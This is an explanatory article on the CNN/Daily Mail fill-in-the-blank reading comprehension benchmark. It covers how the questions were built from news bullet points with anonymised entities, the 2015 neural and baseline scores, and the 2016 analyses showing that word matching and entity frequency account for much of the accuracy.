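# The CNN/Daily Mail reading comprehension benchmark: how word matching passed for reasoning, and how to test for it

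## The reading test built from news summaries

The CNN/Daily Mail reading comprehension benchmark is a set of about 1.4 million fill-in-the-blank questions about news articles. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford released it in 2015 to train computer programs to read, and to measure how well they do it. Each question is a one-sentence summary of some part of an article with one name missing, and the program has to restore the name with the article in front of it. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, presented the scores as a true measure of reading comprehension. A year later three researchers at Stanford University, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, went through the data and found the test easier than people had realised. (A dataset for training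 programs to write summaries, which other researchers later made from the same articles, shares the name. It is a different test.)

### Testing a machine by asking it questions

In natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, a reading comprehension task gives a system a passage and a question, and the system has to produce the answer. The idea comes from the classroom. Chen (2018), in *Neural Reading Comprehension and Beyond*, traces it to Wendy Lehnert, whose program QUALM answered questions about stories in the 1970s. Lehnert reasoned that because a questioner can ask about any aspect of a text, the ability to answer is "the strongest possible demonstration of understanding". Her argument concerns what questions can test, however, and a particular set of questions may not test anything deep.

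Chen uses a children's story to show how much questions differ. A girl called Alyssa reaches the beach after a long trip, and the sentence "She's now in Miami" appears a little later. To say which city Alyssa is in, a reader has to find that sentence and work out that "she" is Alyssa. This is coreference, the linguists' term for two expressions referring to the same thing. Another question is how many friends Alyssa has in the story. No sentence gives the number, so the reader has to keep track of the names and count to three.

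A program can learn the task from examples. Researchers give it many passages and questions with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program until it can produce the answer from the passage and question. They keep some examples out of training, using a validation set to choose the program's settings and a test set to measure its final score. That score is usually accuracy, the percentage of test questions the program answers correctly.

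An accuracy score means little on its own. On a test with four choices per question, random guessing gets about 25%, and a crude rule may get much more. Researchers therefore also report baselines, which are simple methods whose scores show how much of the task a system can do without the ability being tested.

### Why there was so little data

Before 2015, reading comprehension datasets had few examples. One from 1999 had 60 stories for development and 60 for testing, written at an American third to sixth grade level. Systems only had to pick out the sentence containing the answer, and those of the time did so for 30 to 40% of the questions. ProcessBank, a later dataset about biological processes, had 585 questions on 200 paragraphs. Good questions were expensive because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they take expertise and careful design. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting very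 large numbers of internal values, need far more examples than anyone could afford to commission.

For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk $2.50 for each short children's story they wrote, along with four multiple-choice questions about it. Checking raised the cost to about $4 a story. They collected 660 stories and 2,640 questions, in batches of 160 and 500 stories. They split the larger batch into 300 stories for training, 50 for development and 150 for testing.

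Two of their design choices are relevant to what happened later with the news data. First, the stories were fiction and used only words that a seven-year-old is likely to know, so a system had to find the answer in the story instead of relying on an encyclopedia or expert knowledge. Second, the writers had to make at least two of the four questions depend on more than one sentence. Richardson and colleagues said they wanted to stop a program from solving the test by matching words. For the larger batch, they added an automatic check that if the right answer appeared in the story, at least two of the wrong ones did too.

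They then wrote a word matcher to see how far it would get. It slides a window along the story and scores each possible answer by how many words of the question and the answer fall inside, with more weight on rare words. From that score it subtracts a penalty for the distance between question words and answer words. It has no grammar and no notion of who did what. On the larger batch it answered about 58% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25% and human raters got about 97%. More telling is the split by type: 60% on questions that the writers had marked as needing one sentence, and 56% on those marked as needing several. The rule meant to defeat word matching had cost the word matcher about five points. (In the smaller batch the difference was 18 points on the test stories and under one point on the rest, so the effect was erratic as well.)

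Some groups tried to escape the shortage by using programs to generate an unlimited supply of artificial stories. Hermann and colleagues were wary of this because methods that work in a small closed world had often failed on real text. They wanted real articles, and more of them than any team could write questions for.

### From bullet points to questions

They made the questions from the bullet points that CNN and the Daily Mail published with each article. There were usually three to five, each summing up an aspect of the story. Removing a name from a bullet point turns it into a question about the article with a known answer.

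This is a form of cloze question, a sentence with a missing piece that the reader must restore. Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure how readable a text is by deleting words and seeing how well people fill the gaps. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the tendency to complete a familiar but broken pattern, such as a circle with a gap in it. Matuschak points out in notes on Taylor's “Cloze Procedure” that Taylor deleted words mechanically, whereas ordinary sentence-completion tests leave out words chosen to probe particular points of knowledge. The CNN/Daily Mail questions use Taylor's term but fall between the two, since a program makes the deletions but deletes only entities (people, places, organisations and other things with names). The 2015 test also measures how well the reader understands the text, rather than how readable the text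 is.

An item about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson shows how the test is built. The article reports that a BBC producer whom Clarkson allegedly struck will not press charges, and that the BBC has dropped Clarkson after an investigation. The extract printed by Hermann and colleagues names the producer, Oisin Tymon, near the end.

The first step was to collect the articles. The designers released a script, DeepMind's *rc-data*, that downloads them from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Hermann and colleagues discarded articles longer than 2,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

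Next, the script replaces one entity in a bullet point with X. In the Clarkson item, this gives the question "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", and the answer is Oisin Tymon. The script replaces one entity at a time, so a bullet point that names two people can yield two questions. Hermann and colleagues dropped any question whose answer did not appear in the article.

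A coreference program then groups the expressions that refer to the same entity. "Jeremy Clarkson" and plain "Clarkson" belong together, for example.

After that, an arbitrary label replaces each group of names in both the passage and the question. These entity markers look like @entity4 in the data files, but the 2015 paper shortens them. Clarkson becomes ent212, the BBC ent381, the programme "Top Gear" ent153 and Oisin Tymon ent193. Even "British" gets a marker, so "the British broadcaster" becomes "the ent180 broadcaster". Pronouns in the extract stay as they were. The question now reads "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says", and the right answer is ent193.

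Finally, the system randomly reassigns the markers every time it loads the item, so Clarkson may be ent212 one time and ent17 the next. Without this step, a network that saw the same marker for Clarkson in hundreds of articles could learn the same things about the marker that it would have learned about his name.

The yield dwarfed everything before it, at more than five hundred times the number of questions in MCTest.

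| | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 92,579 | 219,506 |
| Training questions | 380,298 | 879,450 |
| Validation questions | 3,924 | 64,835 |
| Test questions | 3,198 | 53,182 |
| Average passage, in tokens | 762 | 813 |
| Average passage, in sentences | 32 | 29 |
| Average question, in tokens | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| Average number of entities per passage | 26.4 | 26.5 |

The averages are for the training sets. Hermann and colleagues split the data by date. The CNN articles start in April 2007 and the Daily Mail articles in June 2010. They used articles from March 2015 for validation and articles from April 2015 for testing, so systems were evaluated only on news published after their training articles.

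The answer is always one of the entity markers in the passage, so each item is a multiple-choice question with about 26 options, and a random guess would be right roughly 4% of the time. The designers defined several baselines, including a slightly less naive one that picks the entity the passage mentions most often.

### Why the names had to go

Hermann and colleagues did this relabelling to test whether a system could read a single document. With real names in place, a system might not need the document at all. They illustrated the problem with Daily Mail headlines, one about a "hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X" and another asking whether fish oils can help fight prostate X. Anyone can fill in "cancer" without seeing either article. So can an n-gram language model, a program that records only which words tend to follow which, if it has been trained on enough of the Daily Mail, where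 fighting cancer is a very frequent topic.

The designers asked a system to estimate p(a|c,q), the probability that a is the answer given the context document c and the question q. In the cancer headlines, p(a|q), the probability given the question alone, is already close to 1, and c adds nothing. When shuffled markers replace the names, p(a|q) becomes almost useless, because nothing connects the label ent193 with producers, lawyers or Jeremy Clarkson until the system reads the passage.

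They used anonymisation only for measurement, and noted that a practical system would use every source of information it had. Chen and colleagues found the case for anonymisation convincing but thought it made the task somewhat artificial. Other software has already marked the entities and linked the mentions, which gives systems help that ordinary readers don't get, but that software's mistakes also make the task harder for them. People find the anonymised items much harder than the originals.

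### From using the passage to understanding it

Someone who followed the news in 2015 could have answered the original Clarkson question from memory, but answering the anonymised version requires the article. Hermann and colleagues argued that the only strategy left is to use the passage, so performance on the data "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

With the names gone, a system that does much better than guessing must be getting its answers from the text. That part of the argument is sound, or very nearly so, but it does not follow that the system comprehends the text. A system can use a passage with very little understanding, for example by choosing the entity that stands near the same words as the blank does, or the one that the passage mentions most often. Such methods are called shallow matching because they rely on surface cues like shared words, nearness or frequency,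 without working out what the text says. Anonymisation does not stop them, because it changes the names but leaves the words around them in place.

The Clarkson item can be answered either by understanding the extract or by matching words. A reader who understands the extract might reason that the man who will not press charges is the producer whom ent212 struck, that the later sentence about an attack on "producer ent193" describes the same incident, and that the missing name must be ent193. But the blank in the question comes directly after the word "producer", and ent193 is the only marker in the extract that directly follows that word. A rule that looks for this pattern also gives the right answer, without using any information about charges, lawyers or assault, so accuracy does not show which method produced the answer.

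One item can't show what the other 1.4 million are like, and the dataset did have some protection against word matching. Hermann and colleagues stressed that the bullet points are abstractive, meaning that the editors reworded the story and did not just copy sentences from it. A program that searches for an identical sentence will therefore often fail to find one. This protection is weaker than MCTest's. MCTest used fiction to keep out outside knowledge, roughly as the news data used markers, but it also had a separate rule to make word matching harder, which had the modest success described above. Hermann and colleagues had no such rule. The editors at CNN and the Daily Mail did not write the bullet points for a test, and a good summary of a news story tends to reuse the story's words.

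The test's validity therefore depended on how many questions a system could answer from surface cues, and the way the test was built did not guarantee that this number would be small. Chen and colleagues started from this problem in 2016, writing that it was unclear what level of comprehension the task needed. The designers had already built one way to find out, a baseline program whose score surprised them. It lines up the blank with each candidate answer in the passage, adds up the distances between the question's words and their nearest matches around that candidate, and picks the candidate with the smallest total.

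## The first scores in 2015 and the doubts they raised

The word-distance baseline answered 50.9% of the CNN test questions correctly. Hermann and colleagues had expected another of their programs, one that analyses grammar, to do better, and it got 40.2%. Their best neural reader (a neural network trained to answer a question from a passage) got 63.8%. These are the test accuracies of all eight systems, in per cent:

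| System | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent entity | 33.2 | 25.5 |
| Most frequent entity absent from the question | 39.3 | 32.8 |
| Frame-semantic rules | 40.2 | 35.5 |
| Word distance | 50.9 | 55.5 |
| Deep LSTM Reader | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| Uniform Reader | 39.4 | 34.4 |
| Attentive Reader | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| Impatient Reader | 63.8 | 68.0 |

### Counting, parsing and measuring distance

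The two simplest methods only count how often each entity appears in the article. One picks the most frequent entity. The other does the same but skips any entity that already appears in the question, because a one-sentence summary rarely names the same thing twice. Skipping those entities raises the CNN score by six points.

The frame-semantic program uses a parser to work out who did what to whom in each sentence, and stores the result as a triple, such as (Kim, loves, Suse). It then tries a list of rules, strictest first. Under the first rule, if the question is "X loves Suse" and the article has "Kim loves Suse", the answer is Kim. The second rule does the same for statements with "is". Later rules accept the same verb with a different object ("X won Oscar", "Tom won Academy Award"), then the same verb with the roles swapped ("X met Suse", "Suse met Tom"), then the same object with a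 different verb ("X likes candy", "Tom loves candy"). If no rule applies, the program picks the most frequent entity that is absent from the question.

But that last resort is the second counting method, which scores 39.3% by itself, so the grammatical analysis added 0.9 points on the CNN test questions. On the validation questions, the full program did slightly worse than the last resort alone (36.3% against 36.6%). Hermann and colleagues blamed the parser, which missed many relations, partly because of the way editors write bullet points. Chen and colleagues thought the parser's poor coverage made the program a bad stand-in for conventional language technology. The 40.2% is therefore weak evidence about what grammatical analysis can do on this test.

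The word-distance method lines up the blank with each candidate, adds up the distances between matching words, and picks the candidate with the smallest total. Words match if they are identical or if the coreference program has linked them, and each question word can add at most 8 to the total.

Hermann and colleagues illustrated it with the question "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown". The article contains "he is good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson", and the answer is Carly Rae Jepson. For the distances below, each name counts as one word, punctuation and the possessive 's do not count, and the coreference program is assumed to have linked "he" to Tom Hanks.

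| Question word | Blank on Carly Rae Jepson | Blank on Scooter Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Hanks | 4 | 1 |
| is | 4 | 1 |
| friends | 3 | 0 |
| with | 3 | 0 |
| manager | 3 | 0 |
| Scooter Brown | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 4 |

A candidate elsewhere in the article, with none of these words nearby, would score 48, so the method easily finds the right sentence. Within that sentence, Scooter Brown has the lowest total, but the question already names him. The method would choose Carly Rae Jepson only if it also ruled out names that appear in the question, as the second counting method does. The published description of the word-distance method doesn't include that step. Hermann and colleagues reported that the method aligned the two sentences correctly, while the parser found neither the friendship nor the management relation in the question.

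### How the neural readers work

The neural readers turn the article d and the question q into a single list of numbers, or vector, written g(d,q). They then give every word a in the vocabulary a probability:

p(a|d,q) ∝ exp(W(a)·g(d,q))

Here W(a) is a vector the network learns for the word a, and ∝ means "proportional to". The network treats entity markers like any other word, so it has to learn from the examples that the answer is always a marker.

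The Deep LSTM Reader is the simplest of these models. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one word at a time and updates a fixed-size vector, its state, after each word. "Deep" means that several LSTM layers are stacked. The version whose scores were reported processes the question, a separator and then the whole article, and predicts the answer from its final state. That state has to hold everything the model needs from an article of about 760 tokens.

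Attention is a way around this bottleneck. The Attentive Reader runs one LSTM forwards over the article and another backwards, and joins their outputs at each position t into a vector y(t), which describes the word at t in the light of the words before and after it. Another pair of LSTMs turns the question into one vector, u. The network then computes:

m(t) = tanh(W₁y(t) + W₂u)

s(t) = exp(w·m(t)) / Σₖ exp(w·m(k))

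r = Σₜ s(t)y(t)

g = tanh(W₃r + W₄u)

Training sets the values of w and W₁ to W₄, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The first line compares position t with the question. The second line turns that comparison into a weight. It computes a single score, w·m(t), makes it positive with exp, and divides by the sum over all positions so that the weights add up to 1. If an article had three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The third line takes the weighted average of all the positions, so a position with a weight near 1 supplies nearly all of r. The last line combines r with the question, and the result goes into the formula for p(a|d,q).

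The Impatient Reader goes back over the article after each word of the question. At question word i it computes new weights s(i,t), which depend on that word and on what it has gathered so far, and it updates its summary of the article:

r(i) = Σₜ s(i,t)y(t) + tanh(W₅r(i−1))

All this rereading gained 0.8 points over the Attentive Reader on CNN and lost a point on the Daily Mail.

The Uniform Reader is the Attentive Reader without attention. Hermann and colleagues made m(t) the same at every position, so in a 760-token article, each token gets a weight of 1/760 and r is a plain average of the token vectors. The Uniform Reader scored 39.4% on CNN, almost exactly the same as the second counting method.

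### What the designers concluded

Hermann and colleagues concluded that attention was the key ingredient, because a machine reader has to carry information over long distances. They believed that the Attentive and Impatient Readers could combine information from distant parts of a text. They also wrote that answering most of the questions required several sentences, and that this was one reason the frame-semantic program failed. Kočiský, the team member who implemented the attention networks, kept both claims in his 2017 Oxford thesis, *Deep Learning for Reading and Understanding Language*. But he called only "some" of the bullet points abstractive, a qualification the original paper had not made.

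"Long distance" can mean two things here. The question may be far from the one sentence that answers it, so the network has to find that sentence, or the facts that settle the answer may be far apart in the article, so the network has to combine them. The formulas show how attention helps with finding. It could also help with combining, since r can draw on several positions at once, but a rise in accuracy doesn't show which of the two happened. The results for long articles don't show it either. The attention networks did only slightly worse as articles got longer, and the effect of length became negligible beyond about 500 tokens, but a system that looks for one good sentence could easily produce the same curve.

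The Uniform Reader is also an odd yardstick for attention. The Attentive Reader beats it by 23.6 points, but the Deep LSTM Reader has no attention either and beats it by 17.6. Most of the gap probably reflects the damage done by averaging hundreds of positions into one vector. Measured against the Deep LSTM Reader, attention was worth 6 points on CNN and about 7 on the Daily Mail. (That may undersell it, since a shortage of computer memory kept the attention networks to a single layer.)

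The other evidence came from heat maps, which highlight the words in an article with the largest weights s(t). In one correctly answered item, the network had to connect "killed" with "deceased", and in the same pair of examples it had to link a marker to a later "he". These articles were chosen because they were short. Kočiský added that the network seemed to combine such signals with rough cues, such as how close the question words were to the candidate. Some of the wrong answers were largely due to errors outside the network. In one, the coreference program had given Kate Middleton and the Duchess of Cambridge different markers, and the network chose the right person but the wrong marker.

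Heat maps later turned out to be weak evidence that a network had used the highlighted sentence, let alone understood it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained a similar network on the CNN questions, with an accuracy of 64%, and checked whether the words with large attention weights were the ones that mattered to its answers. They measured a word's importance by how sensitive the output was to a small change in the word, and separately by how much the output changed when they deleted it. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated, attention scored 0.20 against the first measure and 0.16 against the second. Jain and Wallace concede that neither measure is the truth about a network and that hundreds of irrelevant words may lower the figures. Still, across their datasets the two measures generally agreed with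 each other much better than either did with attention.

### What else was in the numbers

A method with no training at all had reached four fifths of the best network's score on both datasets. Hermann and colleagues saw this and explained it: bullet points, particularly in the Daily Mail, often share many words with a passage in the article. They expected the method to do much worse on ordinary questions. That is a fair account of the baseline's success, but the neural readers trained and took their tests on the same bullet points. If shared words were enough for half the questions, a network could have learned to use them as well, and to add some tolerance for synonyms. (The totals don't show whether the networks and the baseline got the same questions right.)

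The paper also gave figures for how often the right answer was among the entities that the article mentions most:

| Right answer is among the | top 1 | top 2 | top 3 | top 5 | top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 30.5% | 47.7% | 58.1% | 70.6% | 85.1% |
| Daily Mail | 25.6% | 42.4% | 53.7% | 68.1% | 85.5% |

In seven questions out of ten, the answer is one of the five most frequent entities among the 26 or so in the article. Always choosing the most frequent entity answers only about a third of the CNN questions correctly, but frequency considerably narrows the candidates for any method that also looks at the words around a name.

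The paper included these figures because a reviewer had asked for them. NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published four reviews and a reply from Hermann and colleagues. The reviewers were mostly favourable, and one wrote that the experiments confirmed that the dataset needed sophisticated solutions. Another called the baselines "pretty weak" and the rules for combining triples ad hoc, and thought that existing language technology could do much better, perhaps with some supervised training. The same reviewer wondered how well people would do on the anonymised text, and suspected that the answers were often among the most frequent entities, which might make the task easier than it seemed. A third reviewer did not find the heat maps helpful and wanted an analysis of the errors and of how much context the networks needed.

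In their reply, Hermann and colleagues agreed that there was more to do on baselines and hoped that releasing the data would encourage others to try. They wrote that the answer was outside the four most frequent entities more than half the time and within the top ten 76% of the time. But in the published figures, the top three contain the answer to 58.1% of the CNN questions, so it can be outside the top four at most 41.9% of the time. The top ten contain it 85% of the time, not 76%. The published figures therefore support the reviewer's suspicion more than the reply did. Hermann and colleagues did not answer the question about human readers.

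The version sent to reviewers also had a section that sorted the questions into categories. The sceptical reviewer found the definitions unclear, asked for examples, and suggested that the section could be cut if space was short. The section is not in the published paper, which leaves no count to support the claim that most questions require information from several sentences. Chen and colleagues later read 100 CNN questions and classified two as requiring several sentences.

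### Five words around each name

Nobody had yet tested the reviewer's question about context directly by giving a network very little of it, but within months a team at Facebook more or less did. *The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) was mainly about children's books. The team removed a word from a sentence and asked systems to restore it from the 20 sentences before. A network did best on names and common nouns when it stored the text as short windows, longer than a word and shorter than a sentence. The team then tried the same network on the CNN questions.

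For each mention of a candidate answer, the network stores the candidate with two words on either side. From the question, it keeps only the blank and two words on either side. It turns each window into a vector, with a separate set of learned values for each of the five positions, and compares the question's vector with that of every window in the article. A candidate's score is the sum over all its windows, so an entity mentioned more often has more windows that can add to its score. When Hill and colleagues counted only the best window, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 62.0%.

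The 66.8% also depended on a training trick. The data include the right answer but don't mark the supporting passage in the article. Hill and colleagues assumed that this passage was one of the windows around the right answer, picked the one the network already scored highest, and trained the network to rank it above the windows of all other candidates. Without this step the network scored 60.6%.

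In the Clarkson question, a simple count of matching words would pick the wrong name. The question's window is "producer X will not". In the article, "producer" comes just before the right answer, ent193, which gives one match. But the article's first sentence says that the producer "allegedly struck by ent212" "will not press charges", so "will not" comes just after ent212, Clarkson, which gives two matches. The network can learn to give "producer" more weight than "will" and "not", but it is simpler to rule out names that the question already contains, which is also what the Carly Rae Jepson example needed. With that rule, the single network's accuracy rose to 68.4%, and that of a combination of 11 networks rose from 68.4% to 69.4%.

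A network that saw five words at a time, and could not follow an argument from one sentence to the next, beat the Impatient Reader by three points. Hill and colleagues suspected that the Impatient Reader was doing the same thing, at least roughly, because the vector that a two-way LSTM produces at each word tends to reflect the words close by. The scores didn't prove this, and the researchers had no direct test of it. Some kinds of word matching fail badly on the CNN questions, though. In their experiments, the sliding-window program from MCTest got 0.6%, well below random guessing.

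Hill and colleagues described the CNN task as more about paraphrasing parts of a text than making inferences from it. Chen and colleagues took the result as a sign that a system could do much of the test by "very local context matching". They suspected that the 2015 baselines had been too weak to reveal this, so they built stronger ones.

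## Simple systems that overtook the neural readers in 2016

Chen and colleagues built two systems that beat the best network in the 2015 paper, which had answered 63.8% of the CNN test questions correctly. The first was a classifier that describes each name in the article by eight kinds of feature, most of which come from counting or matching words. It scored 67.9%. The second was the Attentive Reader with some parts removed, which scored 73.6%.

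Besides seeking a high score, Chen and colleagues used their systems to show how much of the test a straightforward method could already do, and analysed questions by hand to estimate how much was left to gain. In a conference talk about the work, they labelled the systems "lower bound" and the analysis "upper bound".

### What a strong simple baseline can show

A simple program is useful here because its builders know what it can't do. If a program that can't combine facts from two sentences still answers two thirds of the questions, then the same score from another system isn't evidence that it can combine them.

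Word matching had already done well on MCTest, a set of children's stories whose writers had tried to defeat it. *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test* (Smith, Greco and Bosnjak, 2015) improved the original word matcher by using several context windows and taking account of question types and coreference. The results list on the dataset's website, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, gives the improved method 66.0% on the larger batch of stories, where the original matcher had scored about 58%. A rival system that used syntax and semantic frames scored 69.9% on that batch. On the smaller batch, the improved matcher scored 74.3% and the rival 75.3%.

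A simple system's low score is much weaker evidence that a dataset is hard than a high score is that it is easy. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles and tried a logistic regression model on them, a classifier that adds up weighted features. It scored 51.0 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for answers sharing words with the right one. People scored 86.8, and Rajpurkar and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the dataset was a good challenge. The gap does show that the questions were too hard for that classifier, but a low score can also mean that the baseline is poor. On the CNN data, the frame-semantic program's 40.2% had made conventional language technology look hopeless until a better conventional system beat it by almost 28 points.

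### The entity-centric classifier

That system treats every entity in the passage as a candidate and describes each candidate e by a list of numbers, f(e). The table lists the eight kinds of feature in f(e). The right-hand column comes from an ablation in which Chen and colleagues removed one kind at a time and measured accuracy on the CNN validation questions. Accuracy with all eight was 67.1%.

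| Feature of candidate e | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|
| Whether e occurs in the passage | 67.1 |
| Whether e occurs in the question | 67.0 |
| How often e occurs in the passage | 63.7 |
| Where e first occurs in the passage | 65.9 |
| N-gram match: whether the one or two words to the left or right of the blank also stand next to e | 60.5 |
| Word distance: how far e is, on average, from the nearest match for each question word, ignoring very common words | 65.4 |
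| Sentence co-occurrence: whether e shares a sentence with another entity, or a verb, from the question | 66.0 |
| Dependency match: whether e and the blank have the same grammatical relation to the same word | 65.6 |

The last feature uses a dependency parser, a program that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically and labels the link. In "X cancels show", for example, the parser labels X as the subject of "cancels". An entity in the article counts as a match if it is also the subject of "cancels".

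The classifier then has to turn the features into a ranking. Chen and colleagues state the goal as a condition on a list of weights, θ, with one weight per feature. If a is the right answer, then for every other candidate e in the passage,

θ·f(a) > θ·f(e)

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, so the condition requires the right answer to get the highest total.

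Their printed example is an article about the first gay character in the official Star Wars stories. The question is 'characters in " X " movies have gradually become more diverse', and the answer is @entity6, the marker for Star Wars. In the table below, the matches and mentions come from the printed extract. The distances are invented, as are the weights of 2 for an n-gram match, 0.5 for each mention and −0.2 for each word of distance.

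| Candidate | N-gram match | Mentions | Average distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| @entity6 (Star Wars) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.0 |
| @entity11 (a novel) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 + 0.5 − 1.4 = 1.1 |
| @entity14 (the character) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 + 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 |

The n-gram match here is only that the blank stands between quotation marks, as @entity6 and @entity11 each do at one point in the article. Star Wars scores higher because the article mentions it more often and, with the invented distances, closer to the question's words. The calculation doesn't take into account diversity or whether a novel can have movies.

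The classifier that Chen and colleagues trained is a little more flexible than the plain weighted sum in the formula. They used LambdaMART, a ranking algorithm that builds many small decision trees. Each tree checks a few of a candidate's features, such as whether the neighbouring words match and whether the entity occurs more than three times, and outputs a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, each fitted to correct the ranking mistakes that the earlier ones still make. A candidate's score is the sum of the trees' outputs. The trees let the classifier use combinations of features, for instance by giving less credit for a match when the question already names the entity.

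### How good the classifier was

Chen and colleagues reported that the classifier's 67.9% on CNN beat all the neural readers in the 2015 paper and the best earlier single-system result, 66.8% from Facebook's five-word network. That comparison is slightly generous, because the same network had reached 68.4% when names in the question were ruled out as answers, and scores near 68% on a test of 3,198 questions have a margin of error of about ±1.6 points. On the Daily Mail questions, the classifier got 68.3%, between the Impatient Reader (68.0%) and the Attentive Reader (69.0%).

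The classifier clearly beat the 2015 networks on CNN and matched them on the Daily Mail. Matching them is enough to call the test into question, because Hermann and colleagues had presented the networks' scores as evidence of reading comprehension, and a system with no representation of the article's meaning could get the same scores.

### What the ablation shows

Removing the n-gram match caused the largest loss, 6.6 points. This feature covers at most two words on either side of a name, the same span that the five-word network used. Removing the frequency feature caused a loss of 3.4 points, and removing any other feature caused a loss of at most 1.7.

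These losses measure only what a feature adds when all the others are present, so they don't show each feature's share of the system's accuracy. In the Star Wars example, the right answer has both the most mentions and the shortest distance, so it still wins if either feature is left out of the sum. An ablation would therefore put the value of each at zero, even though removing both leaves @entity6 and @entity11 tied at 2.

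Something like this probably happened with the feature that records whether the question names the candidate. Removing it lowered the classifier's score by 0.1 points, yet the same information improved the 2015 method that only counts mentions by six points. The classifier seems to have made up for the missing feature with others. Removing "occurs in the passage" made no difference because every candidate comes from the passage, so this feature has the same value for all of them and can't affect the ranking.

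The losses from removing each of the eight features separately add up to only 15.6 points, while the full classifier is about 63 points above random guessing. Most of its accuracy therefore seems to come from information that more than one feature provides. Even without n-gram matches, it got 60.5% on the validation questions, about a point below the Attentive Reader. In a news article, the right name tends to appear often, early, close to the question's words and in the same sentence as the other names in the question. Removing one of these clues would not have made the test much harder for the classifier.

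### A neural reader with fewer parts

The second system keeps the outline of the Attentive Reader, with a vector y(t) for each position in the article and a vector u for the question. (The networks that produce them are GRUs, which work much like LSTMs but need less computation.) Chen and colleagues made three changes to the steps that follow:

s(t) ∝ exp(uᵀBy(t))

answer = the entity a in the passage with the largest W(a)·r

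The first change is how the network compares the question with each position in the article. The Attentive Reader added the two vectors inside a tanh layer, while the new version uses bilinear attention, which multiplies them through B, a square table of learned numbers. If the vectors had only two numbers, training might place "cancels" at (1, 0) and "called off" at (0, 1). Multiplying these vectors number by number and adding the results gives 0, so the two expressions look unrelated. But if B has a 3 in its first row and second column, uᵀBy(t) is 3, and the network treats the pair as a strong match.

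The second change removes the layer that combined r with the question again before the prediction. The network now predicts directly from r, which is still the weighted average of the article's vectors. The third change restricts the prediction to entities in the passage, whereas the Attentive Reader's prediction could be any word in its vocabulary.

This network got 72.7% on CNN and 76.0% on the Daily Mail, averaged over five training runs. Chen and colleagues then renumbered the entity markers in order of appearance, so that the first entity is always @entity1. This raised the scores to 73.6% and 76.6% and, they reported, made training faster. Renumbering may help because the network trains on each low-numbered marker far more often than it would on any one of several hundred random labels, and because the number now indicates how early an entity appears, which the classifier had as a separate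 feature. An ensemble that averaged the five trained networks' predictions reached 77.6% and 79.2%.

Chen and colleagues were surprised to gain so much over a network they had mostly simplified. Of the three changes, they thought only the bilinear attention was important, and they made the other two to keep the model simple. However, they did not publish a score for the Attentive Reader with only its attention changed, and the networks also differ in other ways. For example, the new one started from word vectors already trained on a large body of other text. In the talk, they also suggested, with a smiley, that they might have been better at tuning the settings.

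### The Attention Sum Reader

A team at IBM Watson in Prague had meanwhile simplified the Attentive Reader in a different way. The network in Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*, compares the question with each position by a plain dot product, u·y(t), without a table B. It then drops the summary vector r altogether and uses the attention weights as votes:

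p(a|d,q) ∝ Σ s(t), over all positions t where a stands

A name mentioned three times, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, has a total of 0.6 and ranks above a name mentioned once with a weight of 0.35.

Kadlec and colleagues argued that a summary vector can blur the candidates together. They imagined an article that reports a UFO over a city "in January and again in March", and a question about when an observer spotted one. If the attention fell equally on both months, the weighted average of their vectors would lie between January and March, and the nearest word could well be February. Adding up the attention each word receives avoids this, because February receives none.

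| System | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive Reader (2015) | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| Entity-centric classifier | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Attention Sum Reader | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| Stanford neural reader, markers renumbered | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| Attention Sum Reader, best ensemble | 75.4 | 77.7 |
| Stanford neural reader, ensemble | 77.6 | 79.2 |

The Attention Sum Reader helps explain the Stanford result. It beat the Attentive Reader by 6.5 points on CNN without table B or pre-trained word vectors, so a large improvement requires neither. Both simplified networks multiply the question vector with the article vectors instead of adding them, and both do very little after the attention step. Chen and colleagues found that removing the later layer made no real difference to accuracy, so the multiplication is the likelier cause, although tuning could account for part of the gain.

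When the IBM team trained networks with identical settings but different random starting values, the standard deviation of the networks' test accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.5 points, so a one-point lead for a single network in this table means little.

### Two networks with one rule

On paper, the Stanford reader still has the summary vector that Kadlec and colleagues objected to. But Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016), in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*, found that it had learned to choose answers in much the same way as the Attention Sum Reader. Because r is a weighted sum, the score of a candidate can be split up by position:

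W(a)·r = Σₜ s(t) W(a)·y(t)

Wang and colleagues found that, on the CNN test questions, W(a)·y(t) averaged 10.70 where the marker a stood at position t and −0.58 everywhere else. A candidate's score is therefore roughly 10.7 times the total attention on its own mentions, with a small deduction for attention elsewhere. If two names each get 0.4 of the attention, each scores about 3.9, and a third name with no attention scores about −0.6. On anonymised text, then, splitting attention between two names doesn't make a third name win.

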